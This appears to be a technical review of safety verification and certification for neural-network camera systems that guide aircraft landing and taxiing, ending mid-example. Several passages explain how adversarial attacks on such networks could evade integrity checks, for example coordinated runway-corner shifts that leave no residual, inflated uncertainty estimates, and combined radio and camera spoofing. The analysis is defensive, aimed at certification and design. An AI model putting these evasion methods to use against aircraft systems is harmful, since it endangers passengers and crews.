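Cells off the runway have F = 1. Any cell that ends with F = 0 is proved safe, while F = 1 means only that the method cannot rule out a failure. The proof covers starting positions across the whole width of the runway if the heading error is reasonably small, but it is inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft points outward. A second proof shows that an aircraft starting within 10 meters and 10 degrees of the centerline reaches a small region around it within 16 seconds and stays there.

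These guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. The team narrowed that set by restricting the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, because more extreme values often gave distorted images. To measure what the generator misses, they calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This checks the generator against the simulator on the same stretch of runway, but not against a real camera, other weather or an intersection.

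Julian and colleagues had already made a simulated aircraft using this image network leave the pavement by changing pixel values by no more than 0.028. Their attack is compatible with the proof that the aircraft stays on the runway. The two results use different steering laws, but they would be compatible even with the same one, because the generator used in the proof does not produce images with that kind of perturbation.

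### Tighter and faster loops

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced the overestimation in the original method. That method found the range of steering commands for each cell and assumed that any of them could occur anywhere in the cell, although an aircraft on the left side may steer differently from one on the right. It also rounded the result outward to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues tracked which commands go with which positions and calculated two steps before rounding. The region where the aircraft might eventually settle shrank from 661 cells to 240.

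The original proof assumes one steering update per second. More frequent updates normally improve control, but they make the proof harder. At 100 updates per second, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off the centerline moves less than a centimeter sideways between updates. But rounding outward in the calculation can move it a whole cell at each update, as if it were sliding sideways at 17 meters per second.

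*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that a fixed-frequency method verified 90 percent of cells as safe at one update per second, 76 percent at ten and none at 100. The paper's alternative method assumes continuous steering and replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. It verified 84 percent of the cells as safe.

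That figure applies to the network only if the network stays within each error margin, which must be proved separately. Existing verifiers could not determine whether it does for about 80 percent of the cells, even with up to 12 hours per question. They confirmed most of the rest but found a few cells where the network exceeded the margin by about 5 percent. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues widened the margins by 10 percent, which reduced the safe share to 83 percent, but they still could not verify most of the cells.

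*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced a different kind of generator, a world model whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. This makes a proof easier to interpret, because it covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. On taxiing images that neither generator had trained on, a world model scored 0.904 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, while the original generator, which is about the same size, scored 0.849.

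For taxiing, the study measured only image quality. Its new proofs are for a car's automatic emergency braking. With an existing generator of grayscale images, it proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The previous method had left 3,868 cells undecided. With a color world model, the study decided just over 80 percent of the cells. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generated images to real camera images.

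### Patches, paint and fog

Proofs work best when a few numbers describe the change to the image, as with brightness or a small camera rotation, or when each pixel changes very little. None of these aviation studies proves resistance to an adversarial patch, altered paint or fog.

A patch in a fixed location is easy to describe, but each of its pixels can vary over a wide range, which makes the bounds very loose. The verifier also has to repeat the work for every location. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels can occupy 784 positions in a 32 × 32 image, and changes in its size and angle as the aircraft moves add more cases.

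Altered paint raises a different problem: Durand and colleagues' geometry could predict how a given marking would look from a slightly different position, but someone must first specify which markings an attacker might paint. An image generator has the same limitation, because it is not trained to produce markings unlike those in its training images.

Fog is probably the easiest of the three to add. If every object were equally far away, fog would act as a contrast change that pulls each pixel toward the brightness of the fog, much like the change that Elboher and colleagues verified. In a real scene, distant pixels fade more than near ones. With A for the fog's brightness, D for the distance to the object in each pixel and V for visibility:

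x′ = A + e^(−3D/V) (x − A)

For a runway with known geometry, V and A could be the only unknowns, so the bounding method used for camera angles might also work here. The formula leaves out patchy fog, glare from lights and water on the lens, which would need separate models.

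## Do other sensors and consistency checks catch a deceived camera?

Consistency checks catch many false camera readings, but each check misses a false reading that agrees with the data it is compared with. Software can compare parts of one image with each other, successive images with the motion that inertial sensors measure, or the camera's reading with radio aids, radar, lidar and maps. Researchers have tested such checks for landing systems mainly on ordinary faults, and most of the evidence about attacks comes from research on cars.

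### Checking an image against itself

One way to detect an attack is to run two networks on the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the outlines from a network that marks each object's pixels. A pattern that misleads only one network causes a mismatch. An attacker who knows about both networks can try to mislead both, as the FlyTrap team did when it adapted its umbrellas.

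A runway allows a stricter check because its corners must fit a surveyed shape. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adapts a test from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a receiver uses more signals than it needs and checks whether they agree.

The test starts from a pose close to the true one. Let x be the correction to that pose, and y the pixel distances between the corners the network marked and the corners the starting pose predicts. The matrix H gives the pixel shift that each unit of correction causes:

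y = Hx + error

Least squares chooses the estimate x̂ that makes ‖y − Hx̂‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives HᵀHx̂ = Hᵀy, so:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy

The residual r is the part of y that the best pose cannot explain:

r = y − Hx̂ = (I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ)y

The matrix in front of y maps any vector of the form Hc to zero, so if an attacker shifts the corners by Hc, the estimated pose moves by c and the residual does not change.

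Suppose only the aircraft's sideways position is unknown. The illustrative camera, with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, is 1,500 meters from the near end of a runway 1,500 meters long. Moving the aircraft one meter sideways shifts the two near corners by 2 pixels and the two far corners by 1 pixel, so H = (2, 2, 1, 1)ᵀ and HᵀH = 10.

| Shift of near left, near right, far left and far right corners | Position error | Residual | Sum of squares |
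|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 pixels | 2 m | 6, −4, −2, −2 | 60 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 pixels | 2 m | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 40, 40, 20, 20 pixels | 20 m | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If each corner has a typical random error of one pixel, the sum of squares averages 3 and exceeds 26 about once in 100,000 images. A system with its threshold at 26 would reject the single displaced corner but accept the coordinated shifts, including the one that moves the aircraft 20 meters.

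The full problem is harder for the defender because the pose has six unknowns. Four corners can shift in eight independent ways, and six of these match a change of pose, so they leave no residual.

### The test on real runway images

The 2025 landing pipeline estimates the position of each runway corner and a standard deviation for each coordinate. The software divides each error by its standard deviation before the test, so a clear corner counts for more than a blurred one. The researchers used 10,093 LARD images for training and 1,261 for validation, each cropped to the area around the runway. Average corner errors were between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, and every version processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

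On ordinary images, the residuals followed the predicted distribution. The team then simulated a mistake the network sometimes makes, placing the far end of the runway 184 meters too close. The resulting residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no pose fits two correct near corners and two far corners so badly misplaced. This is good evidence that the test catches a large error at one end of the runway, but the team tried only one size and type of error, and no attacks. The team also warns that the test weakens as the corner errors become correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

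An attacker could also inflate the network's standard deviations. If a pattern made the network double them all, the sum of squares for the single displaced corner would fall from 60 to 15, which is low enough to pass the check. Nobody appears to have tested whether a pattern can do this to a runway network.

### A bound on the error that gets through

A test that passes does not reveal how wrong the position might still be. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate that bound. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system marks the camera as unavailable and relies on other instruments. For each direction, the bound is:

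protection level = gλ + kσ

Here g is the largest ratio of position error to residual among the faults the system accounts for. λ is the fault size, measured by its effect on the residual, that the test misses with an allowed probability. σ is the ordinary uncertainty in position, and k depends on the acceptable risk.

In the example, a fault in one near corner causes 2 meters of error and a residual of length √60, or 7.7 pixels, so g is 0.26 meters per pixel. The study sets both the risk of an undetected error beyond the bound and the false-alarm rate at one in 100,000, and the chance of a fault in any one corner at one in 10,000. With those settings, λ is about 7.2, k is about 4.6 and σ is 0.32 meters, so the protection level is about 3.3 meters. The coordinated shift of 40, 40, 20 and 20 pixels moves the estimate by 20 meters but leaves the protection level at 3.3 meters.

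The researchers computed protection levels for a simulated runway 50 meters wide and 3 kilometers long, with one pixel of random error. At a range of 1 kilometer, the bound on position error along the approach was over 400 meters with four keypoints, about 32 meters with 20, and below 26 meters with 30. For comparison, the simulated aircraft in the Michigan landing study tolerated random distance errors of up to 15 percent, or 150 meters at that range.

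Most of the improvement comes from using more than four corners, since four leave only two spare coordinates for finding faults. With many keypoints, the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. That scaling alone would reduce the bound only 2.2-fold between 4 and 20 keypoints, whereas the simulation showed a more than 12-fold improvement.

The 32-meter figure may be optimistic for two reasons. First, the baseline camera is 150 meters up at a distance of 1 kilometer, so it views the runway at an angle of about 8.5 degrees. On a normal three-degree approach, the runway looks more foreshortened. Second, the extra keypoints lie along the runway edges. A plain edge looks the same along its whole length, so a real network could find the edge's sideways position but might not find a particular point along it without a distinct marking or light.

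### Assumptions an attacker can break

Without limits on which measurements can fail, the protection level is infinite, because a fault of the form Hc can be any size. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues therefore assume that only a few keypoints are faulty at once. With four corners and an unknown orientation, the method can cover only one faulty keypoint. Covering two requires at least five keypoints and makes the bound larger.

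The calculation also assumes that keypoints fail independently. If each of the four runway corners has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that all four fail together is 10⁻¹⁶, which the calculation treats as negligible. But an attacker who makes a false surface look like the runway, or alters the whole image, moves all four corners together. Extra keypoints also help less than in the simulation if one false edge line moves ten of them at once.

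The fault rate is a placeholder. Operators have monitored satellite failures for decades, but no comparable record exists for runway networks, and the researchers leave measuring the rate to future work. Even a good record of ordinary failures would not include failures caused deliberately.

The assumption that random errors have the reported size is harder to exploit, because doubling the reported standard deviations hides a displaced corner from the residual test but also doubles the protection level. If that exceeds the alert limit, the attack would only make the camera unavailable.

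### When the network reports its own uncertainty

Both methods need accurate standard deviations. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, added them to an already trained runway network at Airbus. They froze the network, so its keypoints stayed the same, and trained small additional layers to predict how far each keypoint was likely to be from its true position, and in which direction. They then used separate images to adjust the predicted uncertainty until it matched the observed errors.

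The system converts these uncertainties into an uncertainty in position and passes both to a Kalman filter, which combines the camera with other navigation sensors. In one dimension, a wrong camera reading moves the combined position by:

shift = camera error × σₙ² / (σₙ² + σ_c²)

Here σₙ is the uncertainty of the position predicted from the other sensors, and σ_c is the uncertainty reported for the camera. Suppose σₙ is 5 meters and the camera is wrong by 40 meters. If σ_c is 20 meters, the combined position moves by 2.4 meters. If σ_c is 1 meter, it moves by 38 meters, so the filter accepts almost all of the camera's error when the reported uncertainty is small.

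On ordinary landing images, the keypoint uncertainties closely matched the actual errors. The position uncertainties were less accurate, partly because small pixel errors grow nonlinearly at long range. In several images of Charlotte in fog, a condition unlike those in training, the network failed, and its reported uncertainty did not consistently rise. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that a system needs separate checks, such as monitoring for unfamiliar images or testing the combined navigation solution. If fog alone can cause confident errors, low reported uncertainty is poor evidence that the camera is not under attack.

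### Checking against motion

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without using any view of the outside, so a pattern on the ground cannot affect them. They work well for exposing some false images, such as a pattern that makes the runway look 10 percent too narrow at every distance. The camera's distance estimate is then 11 percent too long, so an aircraft approaching at 70 meters per second appears to close at 78. Inertial sensors that recently had a good speed reference would reveal this difference of 8 meters per second within seconds.

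A constant offset leaves no such trace. If the network places the runway threshold 300 meters too close, as it might with a displaced threshold, the closing speed is still correct. The same is true if it places the runway 30 meters too far left throughout the approach. An error that appears partway through causes a jump, unless it grows slowly enough to look like drift in the inertial sensors. An attacker with access to the aircraft's data can also falsify the images and sensor readings together, as in the simulated drone attacks.

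Inertial sensors also help by supplying the aircraft's orientation. This leaves only three unknowns, so four corners provide five spare coordinates instead of two. In Beyer Bruvik and colleagues' simulation, treating the orientation as known reduced the bound on position along the approach at 2 kilometers from over 700 meters to below 140. The bounds on sideways position and height fell from tens of meters to about 2.5 and 6 meters. An attacker must then produce corners that also fit the measured orientation, but corners that match a false position and that orientation still leave no residual.

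For driving, *AD²* (2026) trains a network to recognize attacks from disagreements between overlapping cameras and between successive images. Comparable work for landing is at an earlier stage. The *PASS* simulator supplies matching camera and inertial data for developing such checks, but it does not calculate protection levels.

### What fusion did for cars

Sensor fusion, often described as a defense, combines sensors without necessarily checking one against another. A fusion network blends its inputs into one answer and may learn to rely mainly on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found this reliance in camera-radar systems. Attacks on the camera substantially reduced the accuracy of both object detection and distance estimates, while attacks on the radar had less effect. The paper proposes keeping the camera and radar distance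 estimates separate and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

Even a true comparison between two sensors fails if both make the same mistake. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed the shape of a solid object so that systems combining the two sensors would not detect it. The shape changes both how the object looks and how it reflects laser pulses. They 3D-printed the object, recorded it with real sensors, and found that the attack worked from different vehicle positions and transferred between fusion methods. This is strong evidence that one physical object can evade both a camera and LiDAR, at least at the distances at which cars meet obstacles.

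Studies of attacks on sensor fusion are still rare. In April 2026, Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found seven that attacked fusion and only four that coordinated an attack on several sensors at once. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Sixteen recommended fusion as a defense, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they described.

Khan and colleagues also ran their own digital test, pasting a pedestrian into recorded camera images and adding a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. This produced a confident detection of a person who wasn't there. Because they edited the recordings directly, the test shows how fusion software responds to matching false data, but not whether an attacker could create both signals on a road.

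### Guarantees for camera and lidar together

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, calculated guarantees for fusion systems that detect a car ahead. In the CARLA simulator, the car could turn by up to 30 degrees or be anywhere from 10 to 15 meters away. The method adds random noise to the image and the lidar points 1,000 times and uses the median output, which changes only gradually as the input changes. The researchers tested closely spaced angles and distances, and bounded the result in between. At any intermediate angle, the median cannot fall below this percentile of the outputs at the nearest tested angle:

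Φ(−√(M_c² / σ_c² + M_l² / σ_l²))

M_c and M_l are the largest changes in the camera and lidar data between an intermediate angle and the nearest tested one. σ_c and σ_l are now the noise levels, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the sum under the root is 1, the guarantee is the 16th percentile. The guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence and assumes that the data change smoothly between nearby angles, an assumption the team checked by experiment.

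The table gives the share of 62 scenarios with a guarantee over the whole range of movement. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "located" means an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box:

| System | Sensors | Turned: detected | Turned: located | Moved: detected | Moved: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
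| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs had any guarantee of locating the car over the full ranges, so fusion can provide protection that neither sensor provides alone. But the camera-only system was better than CLOCs at detecting a turned car and better than FocalsConv at detecting one that moved. The paper's conclusion that fusion systems are more robust than single-sensor ones holds only for some designs and measures. The attacker can only choose how an ordinary car moves, so the guarantees do not cover printed patterns or specially shaped objects like Cao's.

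### Can one attacker affect both sources?

A cross-check adds security only if misleading one source does not also mislead the other. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each give a dangerous reading on one approach in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million approaches. If one in ten camera failures has a cause that also makes the other sensor fail, they fail together about once in 10,000 approaches, a hundred times as often.

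Two cameras running the same network share nearly all their weaknesses. A camera and lidar have different weaknesses but sense the same scene, so fog or a specially shaped object can affect both. A map does not depend on the scene, but using it requires the aircraft's position, which may come from GPS. Radio landing signals are a good check on a runway camera because a pattern on the pavement does not change them.

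Attackers can falsify radio signals too. Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, controlled the course deviation shown by aviation-grade receivers. In closed-loop tests with the automatic landing function of the X-Plane flight simulator, the false signals made the simulated aircraft touch down between 18 and more than 50 meters off target. A camera that correctly located the runway would have contradicted the false signal, so each sensor can check the other. To deceive both, an attacker would need to produce the same false position by radio and in the image throughout the approach. That is much harder than either attack alone, and nobody appears to have published an attempt.

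### After a disagreement

When two sources disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that mislead lidar, describes the danger of assuming that the lidar is wrong. A rule that discards any lidar obstacle the camera doesn't confirm would also discard real obstacles that the camera misses in low light. It is usually safer to treat an unconfirmed obstacle or intruder as real. If the sources disagree about the aircraft's position, it is usually safer to stop using the camera until the disagreement is resolved.

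The best response also depends on whether the vehicle can stop. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) designed a response for OpenPilot after noticing that its confidence dropped as the car approached the dirty-road patch. When confidence falls below a threshold, the software uses the image in which it had the most confidence from the last seven, which cover 0.35 seconds. It also widens its estimate of where the lane lines might be, steers by those cautious limits and brakes.

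In closed-loop simulation, this reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55 to 90 percent, depending on the patch, from 0.8–1.2 meters to 0.1–0.4 meters, and the car stayed in its lane. The patches were not designed to keep the network's confidence high, so an attacker who knew about the defense might do better. OpenPilot has also changed its network since 2021.

For a taxiing aircraft, stopping costs little unless it happens on an active runway, so the software needs to know where stopping is safe.

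An aircraft on approach can continue on other instruments if they are accurate enough, or it can go around (abandon the landing and climb away). The climb should rely on inertial and air-pressure sensors, not the suspect camera. Handing over to the pilots works best when they can see the runway and have time to judge the aircraft's position. In fog they may see no more than the camera does. A small drone can hover or land, but only if it can hold its position without the deceived camera.

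None of these responses should begin too readily, because the tests can raise false alarms. At 30 images per second and one residual test per image, a 60-second approach involves 1,800 tests. If each test has a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, about one approach in 56 would trigger one. Requiring several alarms in a row would prevent most of these interruptions but give a real attack more time to move the aircraft.

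An attacker may also want to interrupt a landing. Sathaye and colleagues showed that false radio signals could cause last-minute go-arounds. If a system rejects a landing whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can cause a go-around by deceiving whichever sensor is easier to fool. One go-around is routine, but several in succession use up fuel and delay other aircraft. A landing system therefore needs a fallback for when it rejects the camera, such as a second radio aid or an airport outside the attacker's reach.

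## Should certification require resistance to worst-case attacks?

As of December 2026, no binding aviation rule appears to require a vision network to withstand a deliberate attack. EASA comes closest with its guidance, in which it asks manufacturers to consider such attacks and test for them but sets no minimum level of resistance.

### What the current documents ask for

EASA's existing certification specifications cover neural networks only in general terms. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarizes them as requiring aircraft systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Fog is clearly a foreseeable condition, but it is less clear whether a pattern designed to deceive a camera is one.

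The most detailed text is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue came out in March 2024. Under this guidance, manufacturers should identify security risks that affect safety, including "evasion" attacks, EASA's term for attacks with adversarial examples. They should then document a defense and verify that it works. A separate robustness objective includes tests in conditions such as snow and fog, tests with inputs from outside the operational design domain, and "adversarial" tests.

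EASA defines adversarial tests broadly, as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect how the system behaves. It suggests using optimization software to imitate an attacker's search, then retraining the network on whatever the search finds. These tests apply to the trained network. For the converted version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, EASA lists weather and out-of-domain tests but not adversarial ones.

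None of this is binding. EASA described the first issue as giving applicants "early visibility on the possible expectations". In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which covers more AI techniques and higher levels of automation, and took comments until August 12.

EASA intends its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 to lead to rules. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 of the Act names adversarial examples, but EASA's summary of the proposal does not. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organizations would have to verify a system's performance and robustness. EASA would also limit how critical AI functions can be at first and prohibit safety-related systems from learning in service. A second proposal would connect these general requirements to the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's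 *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first proposal as only the first step, and in September 2026 Ryan reported that EASA was still moving toward the domain-specific requirements.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on avionics hardware, predicts that regulators will recognize the standard as a means of compliance. A manufacturer could then follow it to satisfy the rules, or propose another method.

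Early drafts of the standard left out deliberate attacks, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). The association, which represents US manufacturers, asked the committee to add cybersecurity to the first published version. The treatment of attacks may still change before the standard is published.

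The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan, not a rule. Its draft proposed starting with low-risk uses and designing systems to cope when the AI fails. The Aerospace Industries Association noted that the draft did not specifically address cybersecurity.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Robustness | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance, not binding | Weather, out-of-domain and adversarial tests | Names evasion attacks |
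| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Verification of robustness | Not named in EASA's summary, but named in the AI Act |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft standard, expected to become one way to comply | Part of the development process | Early drafts omitted them |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not binding | Draft called for protection against AI failure | Draft did not specifically address cybersecurity |

Existing security rules may not cover physical attacks on vision models. Since 2020, EASA's specifications for large aircraft have covered "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", such as tampering with onboard data. Someone who puts up a misleading board near a runway doesn't interact with the aircraft electronically. Safety engineers could therefore leave the board to the security team because it was put there deliberately, while the security team leaves it out because nobody has broken into a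 system.

### Why a failure rate does not fit an attacker

For a large airliner, regulators generally expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, written 10⁻⁹ per hour. Let s be a scene the camera might record. The chance of a dangerous error on a typical approach is:

natural risk = Σₛ P(s) × P(dangerous error | s)

P(s) is how often the scene occurs. Suppose one unusual combination of shadow and worn paint always misleads the network, but occurs on only one approach in ten billion. It adds just 10⁻¹⁰ to the risk per approach, and an engineer could reasonably accept it. An attacker who can recreate the scene doesn't have to wait for it to occur. On the approach they choose, the risk is:

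risk under attack = the largest P(dangerous error | s) over the scenes the attacker can create

In this example, that risk is 1. The total risk also depends on how often people attempt attacks, which past attempts don't predict well. A newly published method, a war or a single determined person can change the rate within days.

Failure rates are hard to establish even without an attacker. If a system runs for n hours without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour with 95 percent confidence, so showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate components. Under EASA's guidance, they can include a neural network in that calculation by measuring its errors, adding a margin for unfamiliar inputs, converting the result to a failure probability, and then accounting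 for any later software that catches or reduces the errors.

The margin comes from a generalization bound, which limits how much worse the network could do on new inputs than in tests. Vidot and colleagues give the general form:

P(|r − r̂| ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r̂ is the error rate on the sample, r is the average error rate over all the inputs the network could encounter, b is the margin, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound assumes that the sample and the future inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker selects inputs because the network gets them wrong, so the bound does not apply to them.

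Regulation is possible without a known failure rate, and aviation already manages some risks this way. Software developers, for example, follow a stricter process when a failure would be more serious, rather than calculating how often programming mistakes will occur. The Aerospace Industries Association points out that aviation security works similarly, with three assurance levels, and recommends extending the idea to AI.

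Bird-strike rules for aircraft structures offer another model. A large airplane must be able to land safely after hitting a four-pound (1.8-kilogram) bird at its design cruising speed, and the manufacturer has to pass this test however rarely such a collision occurs. The test specifies the bird's weight and the collision speed, but regulators have not yet agreed on a comparable description of a visual attack.

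### The case for a requirement

A search for the worst case can reveal failures that tests of average performance miss. Vidot and colleagues put adversarial robustness "at the heart of the certification process", and their concern extends beyond deliberate attacks. If a slightly abnormal image can make the output wrong, the manufacturer has not fully shown that the system performs its intended function. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which proposes a design-based route to certification, adds that no finite set of tests can establish correct behavior across a large input space.

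The taxiing simulations support this argument, because calculated disturbances took the aircraft off the pavement but random ones of the same strength did not. However, that attack was digital, and a weakness found by a worst-case search may not be a realistic threat.

Identical software also gives every aircraft in a fleet the same weaknesses. Suppose a natural scene misleads a network on one approach in a million. A fleet making 1,000 approaches a day would encounter it about once every three years. If an attacker recreated the scene at an airport where the fleet makes 40 approaches a day, up to 40 aircraft could be exposed in one day. EASA says that manufacturers who duplicate a function within a single aircraft for reliability should check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. The same reasoning extends to a fleet, though ordinary avionics software also repeats its faults in every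 copy. One difference is that nobody can find a network's weaknesses by reading its code.

The third argument is that operators cannot correct these weaknesses quickly. The Aerospace Industries Association describes aviation as having "long lifecycles and a slow rate of change". EASA told Halldale that developers would have to retrain offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process. Meanwhile, attackers can keep improving their methods. EASA warns in its guidance that no recognized protection has proved effective in all cases, and that an AI system's initial protection may weaken faster than conventional technology's.

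This warning is also a reason not to rely on a one-time test. A network that resists every attack known in 2027 could fail against one invented in 2030, so a requirement would have to continue after approval. EASA already asks manufacturers to decide which data to record in service and which changes should trigger an investigation, but those records would reveal an attack only if the system detected something unusual.

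The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems must meet "the same standards as any other system in civil aviation". Those standards might not require cameras to resist worst-case attacks, because conventional equipment doesn't always resist attacks either. In experiments by Sathaye's team, aviation-grade instrument landing receivers followed false radio signals.

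### The case against

The usual mathematical limit on an attack, ε, has no agreed physical meaning, which is partly why Durand and colleagues define disturbances by how the camera moves. An ordinary shadow can exceed the limit, so a network that passes the test could still fail in shadow. A network could also fail the test because of a faint pattern across the whole image that stays within the limit, even though no object at an airport could produce it.

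The problem is smaller for sensors that output a single quantity, such as temperature, because an engineer can state the largest expected error in degrees. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a project already writing stability and robustness requirements intended to meet ED-324. For cameras, someone first has to define the disturbance. That need is a strong objection to using ε as a pass mark, but not to a requirement expressed in physical terms.

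A requirement must also define the correct response. For example, if a board hides two of the runway's corners, it must specify whether the network should estimate their positions or report that they aren't visible. EASA's adversarial tests do not come from the system's requirements, so those requirements may not cover such cases. Manufacturers and regulators would have to agree on the correct response before the test.

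Another objection is that training for attacks can reduce accuracy in normal flight, as in the earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite. A simple comparison shows when the trade is worthwhile. Let a be the share of approaches that someone attacks, g the share of those attacks that the training defeats, and c the increase in dangerous errors on ordinary approaches. If all the errors are equally serious, the training reduces the total number only when:

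a × g > c

Suppose adversarial training raises the rate of dangerous natural errors from 10 to 12 per million approaches and defeats half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The training reduces the total number of dangerous errors only if such attacks occur on more than one approach in 250,000. Nobody knows the attack rate for aircraft vision, so nobody can show whether the training would reduce the total for a real system. A regulator could still require the manufacturer to measure both the increase in natural errors and the share of attacks defeated. EASA (2026) has said that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", which would rule out a large loss of ordinary accuracy in exchange for an unproven security benefit.

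Critics can also argue that security measures and system design would reduce the risk more cheaply. Because protections are unproven, EASA's guidance calls for systems "capable of failing safely and securely" under new kinds of attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues list many defenses for air-taxi cameras that do not depend on making one network robust, including comparing lidar and camera data, placing sensors in several locations, and using software to detect unusual inputs. Fences and inspections protect the runway regardless of which network the aircraft uses.

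Nobody appears to have published a cost comparison for aircraft. A second sensor adds weight and maintenance, and it must not share the camera's weaknesses. The argument for system design is strongest for aircraft that already carry a suitable second sensor, as most airliners do, and weakest for small drones.

### Physical limits, whole-system tests and reliance on vision

One compromise is to define the threat physically and require resistance only within the operational design domain. Let z describe a permitted change to the scene, such as the size and position of a board or the state of the runway paint, and let Z be the full set of permitted changes. The requirement would be:

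for every z in Z, the position error stays below the alert limit or the system rejects the camera

As in the bird test, the regulator fixes the threat and the manufacturer shows that the aircraft can survive it. Z should include the most harmful pattern attackers can find for a board of the permitted size, not just a sample of ordinary pictures. Existing formal methods can't prove that no harmful pattern exists, so the manufacturer would have to search for one and report how thoroughly it searched.

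Even without an attacker, covering the operational design domain is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps and suggests dividing the possible conditions into small cells. Ten conditions with ten ranges each produce ten billion cells, and testing one image from each at 30 images per second would take more than ten years.

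EASA's guidance also asks for performance tests that cover all pairs of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of ranges, which makes 4,500 combinations to test. This is practical, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once. An attacker could look for such a combination, so the search for failures should continue beyond pairwise tests.

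Another compromise is to test the entire system in a closed loop. In car studies, some patches misled a network without changing how the car drove, and lane-detection accuracy poorly predicted steering under attack. EASA's guidance already calls for tests with the real sensors and connected subsystems. An attack requirement could build on those tests by recording whether the aircraft leaves its permitted path, instead of counting wrong pixels or labels. The results would still depend on how realistic the simulator was, and flight tests could cover only a small sample.

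The remaining proposal would make the requirement stricter the more the aircraft relies on vision. EASA told a regulators' conference in September 2026 that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". The Aerospace Industries Association also wants controls proportionate to risk. If a camera only gives the pilot extra information, the manufacturer might have to show that a false reading is easy to recognize. The manufacturer would have to show much stronger resistance to attack if the camera guides the aircraft by itself.

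This approach fits existing practice best, but developers could understate how much an aircraft relies on its camera. A pilot may be nominally responsible yet have too little time or visibility to notice an error. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Regulators should therefore judge reliance by what would happen if the camera were wrong and nobody intervened.

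### One landing system, with and without a second source

Suppose an aircraft whose outer wheels are 4 meters from its centerline lands on a runway 45 meters wide. It can be up to 18.5 meters off center before a wheel leaves the pavement. An attacker creates a scene in which all four runway corners shift together, giving a false sideways position of 20 meters. As in the earlier example, the corners still fit together perfectly, so the residual test raises no alarm.

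If the camera is the only source of position, the aircraft follows the false reading and its outer wheel ends up 1.5 meters off the pavement. Inertial sensors wouldn't reveal an offset that had been constant throughout the approach.

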